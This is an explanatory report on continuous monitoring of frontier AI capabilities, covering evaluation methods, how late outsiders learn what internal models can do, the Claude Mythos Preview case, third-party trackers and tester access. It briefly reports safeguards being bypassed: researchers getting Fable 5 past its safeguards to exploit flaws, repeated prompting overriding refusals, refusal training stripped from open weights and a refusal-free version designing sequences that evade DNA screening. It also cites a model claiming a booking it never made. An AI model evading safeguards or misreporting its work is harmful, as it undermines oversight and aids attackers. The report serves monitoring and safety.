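# Continuous monitoring of AI model capabilities: how it would work and who could run it

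## What continuous capability monitoring means

Continuous capability monitoring is the repeated measurement of what the most capable AI models can do, done often enough to stay current. A government might use it to decide when a new model needs stronger safeguards, and a company might use it to find out whether its next model can break into computer networks without human help. Much of the data already exists, because companies test their own models and research groups publish scores. It is harder to keep the tests comparable from one model to the next and to get access to unreleased models.

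### Models, tests and scores

An AI model is a computer program that learns its abilities from data. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Early training teaches the model general patterns from a large body of data, and later training refines particular skills, so two checkpoints from the same project can differ widely in ability.

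A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An internal model is one that a company has trained and may be using, but has not released. Internal models are a large part of the monitoring problem, because a company can work with one for weeks or months before outsiders see it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers first use their most capable models internally, without outside oversight. By 2026, they were using these models across whole organisations, including to develop new models.

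An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities or behaviour. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a test in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. The model under test gets tools to verify the customer's identity, refund up to $100 and send a confirmation. In tests of this kind, a second model often plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a grader (a piece of scoring logic) checks the records to see whether the ticket is resolved and the refund has gone through, while another model scores the conversation for empathy and clarity against a written standard. The check on the records matters most because a model may, for example, say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

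Models do not behave identically on every run, so testers repeat each task, and the score depends on how they combine the attempts. If a model succeeds 75% of the time, the chance that it succeeds on all three of three attempts is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Comparing this year's score with last year's therefore requires using the same rule for both.

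A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, uses real problem reports from popular Python projects. A solution passes only if it fixes the problem without breaking anything that worked before. Anthropic noted in early 2026 that scores had risen from 40% to above 80% in a year.

Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing power and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. A capability is therefore something a model can do when competently prompted and equipped, whether or not it usually does it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, ties the word to performance "in specific conditions". If a model scores ten points more than its predecessor but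 also had better tools, the score alone cannot show whether the gain came from the model or the tools.

### Neighbouring activities

Capability monitoring tests what an AI model can do by giving it hard tasks under controlled conditions. It differs from runtime monitoring, which tracks an AI system's actions while it works. For example, a chatbot company may run every answer through a filter that blocks unsafe text before the user sees it. The filter can stop a harmful answer, but a log of blocked answers is poor evidence of what the model could do for a more skilful user or with better tools.

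Runtime monitoring is part of a wider body of work on systems already in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), from the US standards institute, covers this work, which NIST describes as ranging from incident monitoring to field studies. Such work can inform capability monitoring, since an incident sometimes reveals an ability that the tests missed. But it cannot replace capability monitoring, because the evidence arrives only after people have started using the system.

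Pre-release tests come closer to continuous monitoring because they use the same methods, but each describes one model on one date. Government testing has often taken this form. NIST, for example, lists separate evaluations of individual models in 2026, including the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. These results go out of date when a stronger model appears, and they can do so even if nobody trains a new model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent improvement to techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that better tools and surrounding software can push an existing model towards a dangerous level of ability. It suggests that developers watch code repositories, research papers and social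 media for methods that outsiders discover. A monitoring system therefore has to retest old models as well as test new ones.

Forecasting concerns what models will be able to do later, which is very uncertain. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress by 2030 will slow, hold its pace or accelerate dramatically. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that public bodies should not base their plans on any single forecast. It recommends that they maintain a "capability-monitoring function" to detect when new kinds of harm or dependence become plausible. Forecasters also need current measurements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) identifies a gap in the field, the lack of real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid gains.

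### How current a record can be

"Real-time" is a slightly misleading term for this monitoring because a model's abilities change in steps, such as when a developer finishes a round of training or somebody builds a better set of tools. Between steps, the same weights with the same tools have the same abilities, so hourly tests would mostly record random variation between runs. Training is a partial exception because the weights change constantly, but even then testers work from saved checkpoints.

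The reasonable aim of continuous monitoring is to report capabilities after a short delay of known length. Similarly, people don't expect a price index to change by the minute, and they find it useful because they know which month it describes.

Some developers already plan for capability gains between tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, quotes one company that intends to evaluate its most powerful models regularly against "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company says it will set an alert threshold to flag when a model may reach such a level before the next round of tests. This works only if the company can estimate how much a model might improve between rounds, because a sudden jump could take the model past both the alert threshold and the critical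 level before it is tested again.

### The case for public measurement

An early and detailed proposal came in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021), then at the University of Cambridge and Anthropic respectively, urged governments to build permanent infrastructure for measuring AI. They argued that governments lacked information. Facial recognition and tools for faking video had spread through private firms, while governments learned of each development late and relied on expert meetings that were too slow and infrequent. Yet governments routinely used inflation figures to manage economies and had been using infection data to manage a pandemic.

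Whittlestone and Clark base their argument on the claim that AI is measurable. In 2021, researchers published much of their work openly, and many fields had established benchmarks. Whittlestone and Clark also thought that progress was partly foreseeable, because the technologies then affecting society had been in research for more than a decade.

Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement, or gathering information that reduces uncertainty, from monitoring, or repeating the measurement to reveal changes. One of their examples is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit that found commercial face-analysis systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. NIST followed in 2019 with a study of more than a hundred facial recognition systems. Both were periodic audits, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted such results continuously, partly because vendors keep updating their products.

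They proposed that governments measure:

- the potential harms of AI systems already in use, with new measures where none exist;
- activity and progress in AI research, through publication counts, benchmarks and open data;
- the maturity of AI capabilities in fields that matter to policy, such as medical diagnosis or cyberattack.

Whittlestone and Clark foresaw six uses for monitoring. Regulators could check products against the law, and could publish rankings that reward qualities such as fairness. Impact assessments would all use the same agreed measures. Ministries could compare their country's AI sector with those of other countries and direct research money accordingly. Later writers have mostly taken up the sixth use, early warning. For instance, if one company were using unusually large amounts of computing power, officials could expect it to produce a highly capable system.

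They suggested eight deliberately modest pilot projects. Governments could survey who is represented in AI datasets and fund new ones to fill the gaps, or pay for better assessment methods in commercially important fields. They could also analyse publications to judge national competitiveness, or hold competitions, for example to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems. The other four projects would track AI's use for economically important tasks, its adoption by sector, cases of harm, and who controls the talent, computing power and data behind it.

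The proposal covers bias, adoption and national competitiveness as well as capabilities, but it leaves out almost everything that happens inside companies. Governments would test what any customer could buy. Whittlestone and Clark expressly did not ask for privileged access to corporate information, allowing only that firms might share confidential information about emerging security threats. This approach suited a field that published freely, but in 2026 it would leave companies' internal models unmonitored.

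The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body concerned with data and AI, went further on this point in *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023). It adopted Whittlestone and Clark's definitions and their comparison with inflation statistics, but it was writing after companies had become more secretive. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, its leading model at the time, had left out the model's size, its hardware and the computing power used in training. Among the existing trackers the institute surveyed, the *State of AI Report* and Stanford University's *AI Index* appeared once a year. The research group Epoch kept a live database of more than 500 models, but it depended on what developers chose to publish and so missed unreleased ones. Some trackers belonged to individuals or small organisations that might not keep them going.

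The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that a government can gather information that these trackers cannot, because it can receive commercially sensitive information in confidence and compel disclosure by law. The institute suggested a central body with direct monitoring relationships with the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products depend. It also proposed that the UK pilot a national repository of harms and failures, regular data on the use of computing power, and a request that leading companies tell the government when they plan large training runs. Notice of training runs comes closest to early warning of new capabilities, though it reveals the scale of a planned run and not what the resulting model can do. The institute conceded that nobody yet knew how much warning a government would need, or what a government could do with that warning.

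By July 2026, capability monitoring was part of an international research agenda, the Singapore Consensus. The agenda had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI developers and government safety institutes. It includes capability monitoring within the broader category of "ecosystem monitoring", which it treats as part of society's resilience to AI. Ecosystem monitoring means tracking AI systems, data and impacts in the world at large, including who uses computing power, who misuses models and where AI-generated content comes from.

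The two overlap most where companies use their own models internally. Bengio and colleagues, in the Singapore document, call for secure infrastructure through which outside authorities could stay aware of internal uses that cross regulatory thresholds. They add that even basic measures of AI R&D automation, the share of AI research and development done by AI systems, still need to be developed. The document records agreement about what to study, and it acknowledges that determined actors can evade most ecosystem monitoring. Knowing how a model is used is also less informative than knowing what it can do. An authority could know that a company's unreleased model writes most of the company's code without knowing whether the model could help someone design a weapon.

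*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that without state monitoring of AI development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. It calls on governments to require companies to report capabilities. It also grants that benchmarks often fail to capture important capabilities, which is a serious concession because mandatory reports of benchmark scores would often miss those capabilities too.

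### The parts of a monitoring system

A monitoring system first needs access to models and supporting data. Testers can access released models as ordinary customers do, but they need a company's consent or a legal power to access internal ones. Supporting data, such as the computing power used in a training run or a company's own test results, can help them decide what to test first.

The Singapore Consensus asks evaluators to document, for each test, the version of the system, its environment, the task, the elicitation procedure and the criteria for success. This is good practice for a single test and essential for a series that runs over years, because the people who ran the first test may have left by the time someone compares the tenth with it.

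Analysts have to combine scores from many tests to estimate a trend, separate real improvement from chance, and give a margin of error. They then report the results, and somebody has to decide who receives the reports and how soon. A general trend can be public, but details of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks may have to be restricted to a few officials.

One organisation, the operator, is responsible for the whole chain. It could be an AI company, an independent evaluator or a government body. Whittlestone and Clark warned in 2021 that a government could set up a measurement body that never quite connects with the departments that make decisions. They proposed starting with a question that a department already needs answered and building the measurements around it.

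## How late outsiders learn what a model can do

A company can start using a new model as soon as training produces a version that works. Outsiders have to wait through three periods before they have reliable information about it. The company holds the model for a time (H), an outside tester needs time to test it (T), and the tester then takes more time to check and publish the results (P). The total lag is

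L = H + T + P.

H runs from the company's first use of the model to the day the tester gets access. For most outsiders that day is the release, but some testers get access earlier, so the lag varies among outsiders. Different measures shorten each period. For instance, an operator that tests every week will notice changes in released models sooner, but it learns nothing about a model it cannot access.

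### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release in 2026, largely because of its skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanied the model, the company opened an early version to widespread use by its staff on 24 February, after a 24-hour safety review. Anthropic had already seen signs of very strong general ability during training, so 24 February is a late date from which to measure how long outsiders waited to learn what the model could do.

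On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that an accidental data leak had revealed the model to the public, and that some early-access customers were already trying it. On 7 April, Anthropic published the system card and gave access through Project Glasswing to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software.

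Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards for general use. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported Fable 5's return on 1 July. In the meantime, Epoch AI had published an outside review of the evidence on Mythos Preview, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

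| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first wide internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic opens an early version to its staff | 0 |
| 26 March | A leak reveals the model | 30 |
| 7 April | Restricted release, with Anthropic's test results | 42 |
| 9 June | General release of Fable 5 | 105 |
| 11 June | Epoch AI's review | 107 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns after the suspension | 127 |

For a reader who waited for the review, H was 42 days and T + P was 65, which gives a lag of 107 days. The public dates are not enough to separate T from P. Epoch AI had tested the model before 7 April, but the review draws on public evidence, so its date shows roughly when a careful outsider without special access could have reached the same view.

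Part of the 65-day wait was for better tests. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on several established hacking benchmarks, which made it hard to tell apart from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Harder benchmarks then appeared, and Epoch AI combined about fifteen into a single index. Most of them measure how well a model exploits a known software flaw. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

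Epoch AI could not establish a similar jump in finding flaws. Among 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. However, Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. After 107 days, outsiders were still uncertain how good the model was at finding flaws, though they had a fairly good answer about the other half of its hacking ability.

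The name covers two versions. The early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. The lag for the April version must be counted from a date after 24 February, so it was between 65 and 107 days.

The two versions probably also explain a change in the published results. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) after the April announcement, reported that the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the task would take a person 20 hours. The model failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. According to Epoch AI, AISI later reported that the April version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. The first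 report, though recent, had therefore probably described an outdated version of the model.

Testing is hard to speed up without losing information. Before the April release, outside testers gave an early snapshot of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five main insights, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would have needed between several days and a week to reach the same four. But Anthropic describes the test as "severely time constrained", because the tasks take a long time to run and the model could try only a limited number of experiments. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. With a shorter test, the testers would have reported sooner but probably found less.

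Review and publication can take longer than the holding period. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do autonomously, reviews the part of Anthropic's risk reports that deals with automated research. It published its reviews of the February and August 2026 reports on 8 May and 5 November, each more than two months after the end of the month in the report's title. Reviewing a written argument, as METR did, may take longer than writing up a test score. Companies can also hold results back, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December 2026 with the details of weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

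### How long companies hold their models

One case cannot establish a usual holding period, and outsiders have trouble collecting more. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), a study of American and European rules, explains why. When a company releases a model, users report what it does, researchers analyse it, journalists cover it and competitors examine it, so outsiders can learn about it whether or not the company cooperates. Outsiders have none of these sources when only employees use the model, and they depend on what the company chooses to disclose. The March leak was an exception, but regulators cannot rely on leaks.

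Internal models also lack the version numbers and launch dates that an outsider could count from. A company can keep adjusting a model on its own data and connecting it to other systems without declaring a new version. This makes H hard to define as well as observe, as the two versions of Mythos Preview show.

According to Kwon and Casper, the law does not yet fill this gap. Under a proposed US federal act, regulators could request a company's code, data and model weights, but they would already have to know which company to investigate. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, because regulators would need information that they could compel only by already overseeing the company. California requires quarterly summaries of internal use, but a model similar to Mythos Preview, which went from wide internal use to restricted release in 42 days, could complete its entire period of wide internal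 use between two summaries.

In the International AI Safety Report 2026, Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary, and that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Even if a company published every test score on the day it was available, outsiders would still not know how the model performs in real work.

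*Model access for third-parties*, a forum essay from mid-2026, gives the most specific estimate of the holding period and predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. This is a personal forecast, not based on a set of dated cases. The author expects governments to take a larger part in release decisions and to move slowly, and stronger models to need more vetting and safeguards. Companies' need for revenue and their ability to speed up their own tests would shorten the lag, but the author guesses that these will matter less. The essay also says that delays did little harm before Mythos, because successive models differed so little that people lost little by using the older one for a few more weeks.

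The holding period for Mythos fits the lower end of this range if it is measured to the general release on 9 June, which gives about three and a half months. Measured to the restricted release, it was only six weeks. Neither figure independently supports the estimate, because its author knew about the Mythos events when writing. Anthropic also held this model back for an unusual reason, and other companies may behave differently.

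The essay is mainly about when outsiders can use a model for their own research, rather than when they learn what it can do. A tester with early access could report on a model that the public never gets, and people might then learn what it can do only a few weeks late.

Insiders also need time to learn what a model can do. Anthropic reports that its 24-hour review missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only as staff used the model under monitoring. Some employees claimed early on that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. On closer inspection, the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. Late in its testing, the company also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. Anthropic therefore spent some of those 42 days finding out what the model could do, and an outsider who received it on 24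 February would have needed that time too.

### Whether the lag matters

A lag of a few months matters mainly because AI may speed up AI research. Let U(t) be the factor by which the best internal model at time t accelerates research. Outsiders whose models are δ months older get U(t − δ), so the insiders' advantage is the ratio U(t) / U(t − δ). If U grows exponentially at rate g, this ratio is e^(gδ), which is constant over time. A fixed lag gives insiders a growing advantage only if U grows faster than exponentially.

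*Model access for third-parties* illustrates that possibility with numbers from the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI progress. In June 2028, insiders would work 2.8 times as fast as they would without AI, and outsiders with a three-month lag would work about twice as fast, so insiders would be 1.4 times as fast as outsiders. By February 2029 the multipliers would be 84 for insiders and 9 for outsiders. By May 2029 they would be 1,700 and 84, making insiders about 20 times as fast as outsiders. The model is speculative, and the essay argues that these figures overstate the gap, since outsiders tend to work in fields where AI helps less than it does in software research.

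The estimates for Mythos Preview were far lower. Anthropic staff who were surveyed judged themselves about four times as productive with the model as with no AI. The company estimated that overall research progress had less than doubled, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Even if progress had doubled, a 42-day holding period would have contained only 84 days of progress at the former pace.

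It is hard to know how much to trust that estimate. METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case on automated research. METR objected to the survey's small sample and its framing, and to an argument that overlooked how much AI research might accelerate before it is fully automated. That review concerned an earlier report, but the later estimate also depends on what staff say about their own productivity. Anthropic itself was less confident that Mythos Preview was below its threshold for automated research than it had been for any earlier model.

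Even without such acceleration, a lag can do harm if a model makes a large jump. In early April, someone extrapolating from earlier models' scores on Epoch AI's index would have expected hacking ability like Mythos Preview's to arrive about seven months later. By early April, Anthropic had already been using some version of the model for six weeks.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to be less concerned. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. If a hospital needs years to reorganise its work around a new tool, it loses little by hearing about the tool three months late. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Mythos Preview fits this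 description. It did very well on well-defined research problems, yet only one of 18 Anthropic staff in a separate survey thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

This argument is persuasive for most of the economy. It is weaker for hacking, where a small group can use a new ability without reorganising anything, and for AI research, where the organisation that has to adapt also built the model. Slow institutions may also need more warning. If a government takes a year to prepare its agencies for faster cyberattacks, a lag of 107 days uses up nearly a third of that time.

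The suspension of Fable 5 in June suggests that even a few weeks of uncertainty can be harmful. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic says that it then tested older and weaker models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, and that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government may have had other concerns. But those models were already available, and officials with a current record of their capabilities might have made the same comparison before imposing the controls.

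## What can be tracked without the companies' help

Nobody needs a company's permission to keep a record of what released models can do. An outsider can test a model directly by buying access to it or, if its weights are public, by downloading it. Outsiders can also track models indirectly by collecting the scores that companies and researchers publish and estimating how much computing power a company has.

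### Testing released models

A tester with a paid account sends tasks to the model through the company's interface and scores the answers. The score reflects the company's safeguards as well as the model. Claude Fable 5, for instance, could score lower on hacking tasks than its twin Mythos 5 only because its safeguards block some of them. The tester also has to trust that the company is serving the model it names. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey of ways for countries to check each other's compliance, lists this among the main difficulties of testing another party's model.

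The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can run and modify it. The developer cannot later change or retire downloaded copies, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. A tester can therefore repeat a test on exactly the same model years later, or train the model further to bring out more of its ability.

METR has tested several models without their developers' involvement. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes 83 tasks, mostly in hacking, AI research, software engineering and a model's ability to copy itself and adapt. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had a 50% chance of success on tasks that took human experts 30 minutes, which is called its time horizon. Three weeks later, METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reported a time horizon of 35 minutes for DeepSeek's next model, on 76 tasks.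 The five-minute difference probably means little, since the two task sets differed in size.

Each report came out six to seven weeks after the release of the model it tested. The reports also show how much outside testers have to work out without the developer's help. DeepSeek-V3's results depended heavily on its scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and keeps it working on a task. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes called its tools incorrectly or made up their output. The developer might have known how to avoid such failures, so an outsider's score may be too low.

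In June 2025, METR tested six models from DeepSeek and from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. It found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models had about the same autonomous ability as frontier models from late 2024. Evaluations like these, done without a partnership with the developer, account for only 3 of the 15 reports METR lists, and it lists none after June 2025. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and computing credit.

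### Concordia AI's risk monitoring platform

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety group, runs a more regular system. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which began with a report on the third quarter of 2025, tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, biological harm, chemical harm and loss of human control over AI. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Concordia AI briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco in October 2026.

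In each domain, a model receives a capability score and a safety score, both based on benchmarks. In biology, for example, the capability tests include finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and planning cloning experiments, while the safety tests measure how often the model refuses harmful requests. A risk index combines the two scores, so a model's risk rises with its capability and falls with its safety.

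The weights the index gives the two scores can determine which model looks riskier. Suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 50 for safety, model B scores 70 and 60, and model C scores 90 and 70. A is riskier than B on any sensible weighting, because it is more capable and less safe. But C is both more capable and safer than A, so their order depends on the weights. Concordia AI therefore also identifies the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe, which in this example are A and C.

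In the first report, the highest risk index had risen over the previous year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. These figures track the highest value any model had reached so far, which can never fall. One developer could raise it while everyone else's models became safer. The indices of the GPT and Claude families stayed low, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell in every domain except loss of control. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

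The capability scores are more useful for capability monitoring than the risk index. The best score on CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, rose from 25 to 40 in a year, and the best score on a test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7. Four models did better than human experts at finding mistakes in biological protocols. The evidence on loss of control was less direct and came partly from a test of honesty, on the reasoning that a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions.

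The risk index is especially hard to interpret for open-weight models. A good safety score lowers the index, but AISI notes that users with the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse. The index applies to the model as the developer released it, but a determined user may be running a version without that training.

On 29 May, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced the report covering the first quarter of 2026. The report's main finding was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. A reader who relied on the report alone would have waited between 59 and 148 days for news of a model released that quarter.

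In July, Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform. Its August update reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The rise is much steeper than the 17% to 50% in the first report, but the two may not be comparable because the new version may use different tests or weights. A monitor would need to rescore older models on the new scale to find out how much of the rise came from the models.

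### Faster trackers

Epoch AI updates its records more often. It maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one estimate of a model's general ability. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October 2026. By 23 October, Epoch AI had given it a score of 166, three points below the two leading models. Google's partners had been using the model since 30 September, about three weeks before the score was available.

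Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, can be faster still. In July 2026, the newsletter The Signal passed on a report that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The model had launched about a day earlier, and Moonshot had promised to release its weights later, on 27 July. Such a quick score may depend on early access from the developer, which would count as the company's help.

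Faster tracking can also rest on less evidence. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores on Epoch AI's hacking index come from only a few tests. The tests also vary in quality. Of eight benchmarks Epoch AI had recently reviewed, it verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to grade the other four.

Epoch AI is a non-profit that relies mainly on philanthropic grants but also takes commissions. OpenAI paid for Epoch's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and received most of the problems. Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions and testing services to businesses, including companies in the industry it ranks. These arrangements would give a government that wanted to base decisions on the scores a reason to check some of them itself, though they don't show that any score is wrong.

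Trackers can cover a model they cannot test if others publish enough scores, as Epoch AI did with Mythos Preview. But the model's developer decides which results to release, and may have used different tools or computing budgets than a competitor did.

### How far open-weight models trail

Trackers can also measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models, whose weights stay private. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates, and AISI published its first in July 2026.

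| Published | Source | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

In AISI's tests, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. A model may also stall because it cannot sustain a long plan, even if it has the hacking skills for the next step.

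In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months, so it had narrowed. However, AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that by October the newer open-weight model GLM-5.3 had scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, just below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the July and October figures are not evidence that the gap widened again.

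The choice of benchmark also affects the estimate. Open-weight models have trailed by roughly eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. A monitor that used only public tests might therefore expect an ability to spread sooner than it does.

An open-weight release matters more to a monitor than another high score because nobody can reverse it. When the US government objected to Fable 5 in June, Anthropic could suspend the model for every customer. Z.ai cannot do this with GLM-5.3, because people can run copies of the weights on private computers, where the company cannot monitor or block their use. The best open-weight score is therefore a minimum for what a skilled user will be able to do from then on, and better tools can later let users do more.

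That minimum is already high enough to cause harm. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks from security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Safeguards offer little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks but complied after a few repeated attempts.

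Defenders can use the gap to estimate how long they have to prepare. If a closed model gains a dangerous hacking ability in April, a gap of six to seven months suggests that an open-weight model will have it by October or November. Defenders with access to the closed model can use that time to find and fix the flaws it exposes. But the estimate is based on past releases, and one unusually strong open-weight model could shorten that time.

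### Inferring ability from computing power

Computing power offers indirect evidence about models that outsiders cannot test. Company announcements and building permits show roughly how many AI chips a site can hold. The computing power used in a training run, C, is then approximately

C = N × s × u × t,

where N is the number of chips, s is the top speed of each chip, u is the share of that speed the run achieves and t is its length in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. This is the most that the site could have put into one run. If the company used four fifths of the chips to serve customers, the true figure would be 6 × 10²⁵.

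Even the exact figure would be a poor guide to ability. Scher and Thiergart use the size of a training run as a stand-in for risk, but they expect it to become less reliable as better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. The change can be quick. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year or less. A developer can also save effort by distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Signal notes that US companies have accused Chinese ones of doing this with Claude, but adds that distillation would no longer explain the Chinese companies' pace if Kimi K3 really rivals the best Claude models.

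Locating the chips is hard too. Scher and Thiergart recommend following chips through their supply chain instead of searching for hidden data centres, because few companies make them and many small sites can train one model together. They suggest inspectors might have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips. But inspectors would have to enter a building to count its chips, and would need the company's records or special hardware to check how it uses them. Without the company's cooperation, an outsider can estimate who has the capacity for a very large training run, but can't tell who has carried one out.

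Deployment data, such as prices and numbers of users, is weaker evidence still. AISI paid about $85 for a long simulated attack whether it used Claude Opus 4.5 or the more capable Opus 4.6, so the price didn't reflect the difference in capability. Usage figures mainly reflect demand, and models used only inside a company have no customers.

None of these sources can be used to test an internal model. Even the gap between open-weight and closed models is measured from one public release to another, so it leaves out the time a company spent using the closed model privately. If an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview seven months after Mythos Preview's restricted release, the full delay will be more than eight months, because the company had already used the model internally for 42 days.

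## The access to unreleased models that testing requires

A company that lets an outsider test an internal model may give the tester little more access than a customer gets, or almost as much as its own researchers have. The kind of access determines which questions about the model's abilities the tester can answer.

### What each kind of access is good for

The simplest arrangement lets a tester send tasks to the unreleased model and read its answers. This is enough to estimate what ordinary users will be able to do with it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this as the company's default, with deeper access when a test needs it. Request caps can be a problem because a tester needs many attempts to tell ability from luck. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, Google DeepMind gave testers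 of Gemini 2.5 Pro higher caps than it gave customers, and Z.ai said it set none.

Developers usually safeguard a released model with separate filters that block dangerous requests and with training that teaches the model itself to refuse them. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, examined GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the filters off, but the model still refused much of a protein-design test. SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining answers.

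For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version without trained refusals. One task was to design genetic sequences that get past the screening used by DNA suppliers. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version intended for launch refused outright, while the railfree version scored higher than any other model SecureBio had tested. With only the launch version, SecureBio could not have learned whether the model had the skill.

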